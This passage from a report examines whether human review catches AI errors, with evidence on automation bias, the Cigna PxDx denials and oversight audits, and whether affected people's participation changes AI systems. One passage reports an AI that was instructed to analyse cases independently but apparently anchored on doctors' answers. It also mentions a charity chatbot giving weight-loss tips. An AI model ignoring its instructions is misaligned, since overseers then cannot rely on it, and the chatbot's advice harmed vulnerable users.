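| Lecturer and software mark separately | 387 hours | 80 |
| Lecturer looks only after a complaint | 13 hours | 10 |

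In the first row, the lecturer spends five minutes on each essay and notices 30% of the wrong marks. In the second row, the lecturer also gets 100 essays wrong, but makes the same mistake as the software on only 20 of them. A colleague then reads the 160 essays where the lecturer and the software disagree. In the third row, 40 students complain, and 10 of them have marks that are too low.

The numbers are invented, but they show what each design is good for. Having the lecturer mark separately takes more work than not using the software, but it also exposes 80 of the lecturer's own mistakes. Waiting for complaints takes little work, but it misses most marks that are too harsh and all that are too generous, because nobody complains about a generous mark. None of the designs reliably catches a mistake that the lecturer and the software both make.

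### A wrong mark with two labels

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in Greece on reviewers who see the mark first. The researchers asked 1,339 working teachers to check a mark that was deliberately wrong. Each teacher saw one pupil's answers to an exercise in the teacher's own subject, a list stating which of the five parts were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10.

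The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the mark came from a colleague and told the others that it came from an algorithmic grading system. They also randomly varied whether the mark was too harsh or too generous. The pupil deserved 8 in the harsh version, with four parts correct, and 2 in the generous version, with only one correct. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

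| Version | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Generous | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

In the harsh version, the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%, after the researchers adjusted for differences between teachers and regions. The raw averages differ by about 14%. In the generous version, the label had no statistically significant effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out one as large as in the harsh version. When the researchers analysed the two versions together, they found that the label's effect differed between them.

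The teachers left much of the error in place, regardless of who they were told had made it. Even when a harsh mark was attributed to a "colleague", their final marks were still 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, compared with an original error of 3 points. No group marked the exercise without seeing a suggestion, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error was due to anchoring. Some teachers may simply dislike giving a pupil 2 out of 10.

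To explain the result, the researchers asked teachers to rate whoever had given the first mark. Their analysis attributes about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks to how able the grader seemed and 47% to how responsible it seemed. These shares overlap, so they total more than 100%. The researchers suggest that harshness itself made the algorithm look competent. But the teachers gave these ratings after marking, and those who had let a low mark stand may have rated the AI more highly to justify their decision. The paper also reports that teachers thought the AI less able than a colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' explanation.

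The effect seemed strongest among younger, better educated and more technically confident teachers, though the estimates for some of these groups overlap. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that teachers' distrust of AI had not made them more vigilant.

The experiment used a made-up pupil, no pile of other scripts to mark, and a list that almost gave away the answer. Real marking is more ambiguous, which might make teachers rely on the software more or trust their own judgement more. Each teacher also checked only one mark, so the experiment can't show whether they would learn from repeated mistakes. If the result holds in schools, it is bad for pupils, because teachers clearly deferred more to the AI than to a colleague only when the mistake lowered the pupil's mark.

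### Ofqual on the price of checking

Ofqual's working paper on AI marking compares several ways of combining examiners and software. If an examiner reviews every AI mark, the exam board saves no money, and the examiner may anchor on the AI's mark or accept it uncritically. If the examiner and the AI mark in parallel and the board investigates large differences, the examiner doesn't anchor on the AI's mark. This improves the marking but doesn't make it cheaper, because the examiner still has to mark every script.

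The cheaper designs raise fairness problems. A board could have examiners check a sample of the AI's marks, but if they found one that nobody could explain, the board might have to mark every script again. It could also send examiners only certain scripts, such as the kinds that the AI marks less accurately. Some students would then face slightly different criteria from others, and the board would have to keep checking that it was picking the right scripts. Ofqual notes that the confidence levels current AI systems report are not always reliable.

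A medical experiment found another difficulty with leaving the doubtful cases to people. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time, and did worse with inaccurate AI advice. When the AI withheld its advice in some cases, their accuracy partly recovered, to 55%, but they became more likely to undertreat patients who needed help. They may have taken the missing advice as a sign that nothing was wrong.

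Ofqual also cites research suggesting that people may be worse at checking work than at doing it, particularly when most of it is correct. A lecturer who has just confirmed 95 correct marks has little reason to read the next essay closely. The problem could grow over the years, because teachers learn to judge essays partly by working as examiners. If software did most of the marking, fewer people would be able to tell when it was wrong.

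### Doctors who get wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

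The doctors with the faulty recommendations scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and the comparison group scored 85%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. But the comparison group received correct advice, so the trial doesn't show how the misled doctors would have done with no advice.

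Good software makes far fewer mistakes than the researchers planted. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. A wrong AI answer turned a correct diagnosis into an incorrect one only 12 times, or in 0.2% of all the diagnoses.

That is reassuring about the software but not about the review. In 93 of the 120 cases where the AI was wrong, the pathologist ended up with the same wrong answer. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. So pathologists had been right alone in at most 39 of the 120 cases, and in 12 of them, or nearly a third, they gave up the correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's answer.

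*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found that wrong AI advice led participants to overturn correct first judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't raise that rate, but it seemed to make the errors more severe.

Warnings can help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. If all the models made the same mistake, it would presumably still get a green light.

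Reviewers can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and, on average, did no better with them than without them.

### When two opinions are better than one

A person and an AI can do better together if they make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 40,762 diagnoses by doctors of 2,133 written cases, and separate diagnoses of the same cases by five language models. A computer combined the answers, giving more weight to the more accurate sources. Groups that combined doctors and models beat individual doctors, individual models, and groups of only doctors or only models.

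Most of the models outperformed the average doctor, yet adding a doctor still helped. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, an individual doctor listed it 30% to 38% of the time. The models are now old, and doctors may add less to newer ones. The doctors also didn't work with the models, because a computer combined their diagnoses. In a live trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* found that students who used a model made more accurate diagnoses than either unaided students or the model alone.

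These results favour getting a person's opinion before showing them the AI's, but when the AI is usually right, this order loses the benefit of anchoring on a good answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US doctors to consult an AI system either from the start or after answering alone. The AI-first group scored 85% and the other group 82%, not a significant difference, and both beat the 75% that doctors scored without AI. However, the AI-first group did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

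The AI also seemed to anchor on the doctors' answers. In the group where doctors answered first, they pasted their answers into the system. It had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't. An organisation that wants two independent opinions therefore has to keep each reviewer from seeing the other's answer.

### 1.2 seconds a claim

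Some human reviews are too quick to catch the machine's mistakes. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx, a system that the US insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. PxDx compares a test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it, and flags any mismatch. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

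Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reviews took about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, they would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the two months. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

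Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny. If the list is right, having a doctor open each file adds little except cost. But a list can't allow for every patient. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for the test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

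Few patients appeal. ProPublica found a Cigna document that expected 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, while the plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against the company puts the share at roughly 0.2%. At either rate, at least 95% of the denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and treatments. Cigna said that nobody is denied care, because the review comes after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when it denies a claim. It also said that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". A matching list is certainly much simpler than a language model, but a doctor who signs without looking won't correct the mistakes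 of either one.

Cigna's health plans stated that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge in California, Dale Drozd, rejected Cigna's argument that this wording let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He let the lawsuit proceed on a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to members. But three plaintiffs couldn't sue over the algorithm, PxDx, because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that it had not been used on their claims. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) adds that none of the plaintiffs had given enough facts to support a claim for the denied benefits.

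Two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by 24 August 2026, when the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The proposed timetable would give the plaintiffs until 29 October to argue that they should represent other patients too. The court had earlier scheduled a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit was under way in Connecticut, and no court had decided whether Cigna broke the law.

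### Can review make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies from around the world.

Green's argument begins with policies that let public bodies use algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees the algorithms. Green wrote about governments, but insurers and universities also defend their systems by pointing to human oversight, so the argument applies to them too.

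Green's next premise is that people can't do what the policies expect, because they accept bad advice and override good advice. The findings on the Greek teachers, the pathologists and the radiologists who gave the AI too little weight support this. The trials in which people and AI did better together are evidence against it, at least as a general rule. Ofqual cites a research review by Laux and colleagues that found "ample support" for keeping humans involved in decisions made with AI.

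Green also argues that if the check doesn't work but people believe it does, it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. A public body can then adopt a system that it could not otherwise have justified. This premise is the hardest to test because we would need to know what the body would have done without the rule. It might have used the same algorithm with no reviewer. A promise of human review can also expose a bad system, as in the Cigna case, where it gave the patients a reason to sue. But they might never have known about the 1.2 seconds if reporters had not obtained the company's records.

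Green adds that oversight moves the blame from those who chose the algorithm to the employee who failed to correct it. Courts don't have to accept this, and the patients are suing Cigna rather than its doctors. Inside a university, though, the lecturer who approved a wrong mark could easily be blamed for software that somebody else bought.

Green argues that before using an algorithm, a public body should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then submit this evidence for public approval. Green doesn't conclude that organisations should simply remove the reviewer. The case for demanding evidence holds despite most of the objections, because even someone who believes in human review needs to know whether a particular reviewer catches mistakes.

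### How to tell whether a review is real

An auditor could test a review by checking six conditions.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Enough time | Compare the time reviewers spend on a case with the time a careful reading takes. |
| An independent first judgement | Check that the system hides the AI's answer until reviewers have recorded their own. |
| Access to the record | Check which documents reviewers open, and whether they can ask the patient or student for more. |
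| Power to change the result | See whether changes take effect, and whether they need a manager's approval. |
| No target tied to agreement | Read the reviewers' scorecards, targets and pay rules. |
| Planted errors | Insert known mistakes and count how many the reviewers correct. |

Independent judgement takes the most time, but an organisation can limit it to a random sample. In the example of the 1,000 essays, marking 100 separately would take 33 hours, plus about five for the disagreements. This would correct only about eight of the software's wrong marks, but it would let the organisation estimate how many there are in the other 900 essays.

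Access to the record may not be enough. The file of the woman with the broken hip might not mention her stairs, so a physician could read the whole file and not know about them unless somebody asked her. Staff targets can make review ineffective even when the other conditions are met, which is why the allegation that UnitedHealth judged staff by how closely they followed nH Predict's forecasts is so important to that case. In WISeR, a clinician must review each denial, but the clinician's employer earns money only if the denial stands.

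Testing human reviewers requires planting errors among the AI's decisions, because the number of decisions reviewers change is ambiguous. If they change 1%, the AI may be excellent or the reviewers may not be reading. If an insurer plants 100 wrongful refusals and the reviewers correct 60, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

The auditor also has to count the correct decisions that reviewers make wrong. Suppose the AI gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and reviewers correct 30 of those but wrongly change 4% of the other 950. That leaves 58 wrong decisions, 8 more than without review. If reviewers wrongly changed only 1%, about 30 would remain. As AI systems become more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions they could wrongly change, so a review that once reduced errors can begin to increase them.

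The planted cases should be copies of old ones, so that no real patient or student receives a false decision. Their errors should resemble those the software makes. Reviewers should know that some cases are planted but not which. Knowing this may lead them to read every case more carefully, so the results could overstate how well they would do without the test, which is a good reason to keep it running.

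## Does giving affected people a say change the system?

Reviewers can correct a system's mistakes, but they rarely get to ask whether it does the right job. The people it affects could raise that question before the system goes into use, if someone consulted them and had to act on what they said.

### Eight rungs

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on city planning, described public participation as a ladder with eight rungs. The higher the rung, the more power people have over a decision. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies the ladder to AI. The examples in this table are invented.

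| Rung | What it could look like |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | An insurer appoints patients to a panel so that it can use their names in advertisements. |
| Therapy | A university runs a course to cure students of their distrust of AI marking. |
| Informing | A company publishes a report on how its chatbot works. |
| Consultation | A hospital surveys patients or holds a workshop, then decides alone. |
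| Placation | Two patients get seats on a board of eleven. |
| Partnership | Students and lecturers design the rules for AI marking together, and neither side can change them alone. |
| Delegated power | A patients' council can veto the software. |
| Citizen control | A patients' organisation owns the system and hires the developer. |

Arnstein called informing, consultation and placation "tokenism", because people can receive information and give their views, but nobody has to do what they ask. *The urban right to AI* (2026) puts user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports in this category when they give people no enforceable influence. Activities with the same name can belong in different categories. For example, "co-design" is a partnership if patients can refuse a design, but a consultation if the developer can ignore them.

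A panel with a veto can still use it badly if its members know too little. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) stresses that participation depends on how well informed people are, and that the practitioners who deal with them directly often have to inform them. A developer that sells software to insurers deals with the insurers' staff and may never meet the patients who need the information.

*Automated triaging of head MRI examinations using convolutional neural networks* (2021) reports how researchers consulted 30 members of charities such as the Stroke Association about software that would move abnormal head scans to the front of the reporting queue. Twenty-nine strongly agreed that people with abnormal scans should jump the queue while the others waited longer, and one agreed. Because they all supported the plan, we can't tell whether their opposition would have stopped it. The question,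 as reported, also assumed that the software would sort the scans correctly. The members might have had more to say about the risk that it would miss a patient's tumour and make that patient wait longer.

### How often do affected people decide anything?

Most participatory AI goes no further than informing or consulting people, according to earlier research cited in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026). *The Right to AI* reaches a similar view, adding that ordinary AI practice rarely reaches partnership or citizen control. A 2023 review by Delgado and colleagues, described in *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), found that projects differed widely in how much influence they gave people.

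Mushkani's own collection of 131 projects looks more encouraging. Mushkani classes 39 as led by communities, 26 as co-design and only 6 as public consultation. But the collection leaves out projects that tested a system on users without letting them influence decisions, so it can't show how common such projects are. It also depends on what projects publish about themselves, and more than half of them are in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Kenya.

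The collection is more informative about when people take part. They helped define the problem in 85 projects, govern the system in 72 and evaluate it in 57, but they helped train the model in only 16 and develop it in 9. Many projects count at several stages. This gap could matter a great deal, because a technical choice can undo what people agreed earlier. Patients might agree with a hospital that its software should find those who most need help, and never learn that the developer then trained it to predict cost instead, like the software Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

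Mushkani's counts don't measure how often people's input changed a decision. Mushkani proposes that every project at least record which decisions people influenced and how their input reached the decision-makers.

### A patients' panel for NHS scans

The NHS AI Lab, part of England's health service, once planned a national collection of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans that companies and researchers could use to build AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) set out how patients could influence who got access. The Institute, a British research body, proposed seven steps:

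1. The developer's team spends three to five hours answering questions about the best and worst that could happen, who might be harmed and how to prevent it.
2. An NHS data access committee turns away incomplete or careless applications.
3. Patients and members of the public discuss the team's answers at a workshop.
4. The team revises its answers.
5. The committee decides whether to grant access to the scans.
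6. The Lab publishes the assessment.
7. The team updates it as the project develops, for example after a major change to the model.

The workshops would follow the method of a citizens' jury, in which members of the public hear evidence, question experts and reach a judgement. The Lab would recruit a paid panel of 25 to 30 people from groups that often go unheard, and 8 to 12 of them would attend each workshop. After an introduction to AI in healthcare, they would hear the developer present its system, and two independent experts, called "critical friends", would help them examine it. An NHS note-taker would write an account for the committee, and the panellists would check it. The committee could then see whether the developer had left out an awkward point.

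The panel could not refuse an application, so its workshops belong on the consultation rung. The committee could refuse one, but only two of its 11 members would represent patients, and the Institute acknowledged that this might leave them with little power. If the committee voted by simple majority, those two would need four other members to vote with them to block a project. The committee's guidelines also told members to consider whether a patient would find the developer's precautions reasonable. The panel could have answered that question itself, and its answer could have counted in the committee's decision.

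Consultation changed the plan in one respect, though in response to developers' difficulties rather than patients'. In an early version, developers would have run their own workshops. Interviews showed that some developers, especially small ones, lacked the money and staff to do this, so the Institute gave the job to the Lab. This also took away the developers' chance to play down what the panel said.

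The Lab began a trial in spring 2022, according to slides by the research company Ipsos (2022). NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, last edited in February 2026, still describes the trial as under way but also says the programme has finished. It gives no results, so no decision about access to NHS scans can be shown to have changed because of what patients said.

The Institute had warned that the committee had no basis in law and that its future would be uncertain if the NHS moved its money elsewhere. Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* reports that by May 2024 the government had cut the Lab's budget from a promised £250 million to £139 million. Nothing links the cut to the missing results, but it shows how vulnerable such a scheme is to changes in funding.

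The Lab could easily have measured the panel's influence by having the committee record a provisional decision on each application before the workshop and compare it with the final one.

### An algorithm published before use

A review before deployment led Missouri to delay a new algorithm for deciding who qualified for Medicaid services. Pi and colleagues describe how the state published the algorithm and let the public examine it before using it, and how legal aid groups and a formal audit found systematic errors. By October 2024 the state had switched to the new algorithm. Some people still lost benefits and needed legal help, but the losses were smaller than early projections.

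We can't separate the influence of the legal aid groups from that of the audit. The groups were also unusual participants, since they see what happens to many clients and know how to sue. The review was only a consultation on Arnstein's ladder, but Missouri's officials had good reason to take it seriously because a lawsuit in Arkansas had already forced that state to replace its home care algorithm.

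### Families in New Jersey, teachers in Houston

Students and parents have changed decisions about AI too, though in the best-documented disputes nobody had invited them to take part. In England, protests in 2020 helped get the exam algorithm withdrawn within days. Students at Westfield High School in New Jersey and their parents helped change the law.

In October 2023, AI-generated nude images of girls at the school began circulating. School officials suggested that the images had been deleted and were no longer circulating, implying that the harm was over. Parents organised, the national press covered the story, and the families' campaign joined a wider one by other victims and public-interest groups. New Jersey made deceptive deepfakes a crime in April 2025, and the federal Take It Down Act became law in May.

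Pi and colleagues credit this campaigning with both changes, but so many people took part that nobody can say how much the Westfield families contributed. The school had not chosen the software that made the images. The new laws address abuse of AI and don't give students or parents a say in which systems a school buys.

Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, software that estimates how much each teacher adds to pupils' test results. Teachers could not check their scores because the method was a trade secret. Their union sued in 2014 on the grounds that the scores could not be checked, so the teachers did not have to prove them wrong. In a settlement in October 2017, the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who had no way to challenge them.

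### What people demand and how organisations resist

Pi and colleagues searched for disputes in a public database of AI incidents, two academic collections and the press. They found 87 candidates and kept the 43 in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. One researcher classified every case, and two others each checked half.

Some people wanted a remedy for themselves, such as compensation or a corrected grade. Others wanted an organisation to repair or abandon a system, or lawmakers to restrict it. Demands often widened during a dispute, from one bad decision to the design of the system and how the organisation had adopted it. In Idaho, people on Medicaid complained about their budgets and about being excluded from the decisions behind them.

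Organisations resisted in six main ways.

| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech, not a product. |
| Deny or play down the harm | A vice-president of NEDA, a US eating disorders charity, accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot. |
| Restrict challenges | Arkansas argued that people must exhaust the state's own appeals before going to court. |
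| Defend the algorithm | Arkansas called its home care algorithm "much more objective" than human assessors. |
| Keep information secret | Houston teachers could not at first examine the software that rated them. |
| Concede a little or delay | Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted changing the system for everyone. |

These tactics often failed eventually, but they took up time that the people affected could hardly spare. In May 2023, NEDA replaced a helpline staffed by people with a chatbot, which gave users weight-loss tips. The charity suspended the chatbot in June, after others had confirmed the complaints. The Arkansas dispute lasted seven years, until a 2023 settlement required the state to pay damages and explain future cuts in detail. In Idaho, a court found the state in contempt in March 2025, eight years after the settlement meant to end the dispute.

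Challenges succeeded fastest when the harm was immediate, people could trace it to one decision, and the organisation could easily switch to an alternative. In December 2020, an algorithm at Stanford's hospitals left frontline junior doctors out of the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations. They protested, and within days Stanford apologised and let people allocate the vaccine instead. Patients whose insurer stops paying for a nursing home are in a much weaker position. They lose their cover one at a time, seldom meet each other, and are challenging a system that may save the insurer money.

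In 16 of the 43 disputes, Pi and colleagues record that the organisation abandoned a system or plan. In six, they record only a symbolic result or no result. These figures don't give a general success rate, because the disputes had all attracted attention and one of the academic collections they drew on was about systems that organisations had discontinued.

### Can better design answer the critics?

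Critics object that members of patient and student panels represent only themselves, and a small panel will indeed miss things. Suppose one patient in 20 lives alone and sleeps upstairs. A panel of ten people chosen at random would include no such patient 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a panel of 30 would include none 21% of the time. Recruiting people from groups that often go unheard, as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed, makes it more likely that somebody will raise a problem the panel would otherwise miss. The panel can't show how common the problem is, but a survey can once the panel has identified it. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) adds a useful safeguard, recording when an expert or an organisation speaks in place of affected people.

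Panel members also work, often for nothing, on a product that somebody else will sell. Paying them would help, though the Institute concedes that the fee may not reflect their effort. Payment may also make members reluctant to criticise whoever pays them. An independent body could reduce this risk by choosing the members and appointing them for a fixed term. These arrangements don't help people who protest or sue, who may spend years on a dispute unpaid.

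Lay people don't need to read code to say that stairs matter, or whether a false accusation of cheating is worse than a missed one. For questions that do need some technical knowledge, organisers can brief them and check what difference the briefing makes. In the workshops described in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), participants rate five scenarios for risk and for how much transparency they would require. At the next workshop they get a 20-minute briefing on what explanations of AI can and can't do, then rate the same scenarios again. If their answers change, they may have understood more or may simply have adopted the presenter's opinion. Organisers could find out which by giving different groups different presenters.

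Patients can't verify a developer's claim that its software is 95% accurate from a briefing. They need independent experts with access to the data, like Missouri's auditors. Patients may also defer to experts on questions that aren't technical. The charity members consulted about head scans said they would generally be guided by the neuroradiologists. Deferring to them makes sense for reading a scan, but less sense for deciding which patients should wait.

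Good design can do least about the complaint that consultation changes nothing. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* proposes a ledger that links what people contribute to changes in the system or its rules. A deployer required to fill in the ledger could no longer ignore a panel's advice without leaving a record, but it could still reject every suggestion.

Gaikwad and colleagues found a similar gap between openness and power in North Carolina, where they interviewed nine members of the state's AI council and read its policies. The state directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document gives those people no enforceable right. Its AI-specific rules on challenging and correcting decisions are only advisory. The researchers warn of "legitimacy before protection", meaning that a public plan may win people's trust before they can challenge anything.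 They present this as a risk to test, not a finding. Affected people also have no right to take part in impact assessments under the EU's AI Act.

How much power a panel needs depends on why the system is at fault. If a hospital has chosen a poor proxy by mistake, it may welcome the correction, and consultation may be enough. An insurer that saves money when patients go home early has a reason to consult them without changing anything. Its patients would need a power the insurer couldn't take back, such as a legal right to have the software suspended until a regulator had examined it.
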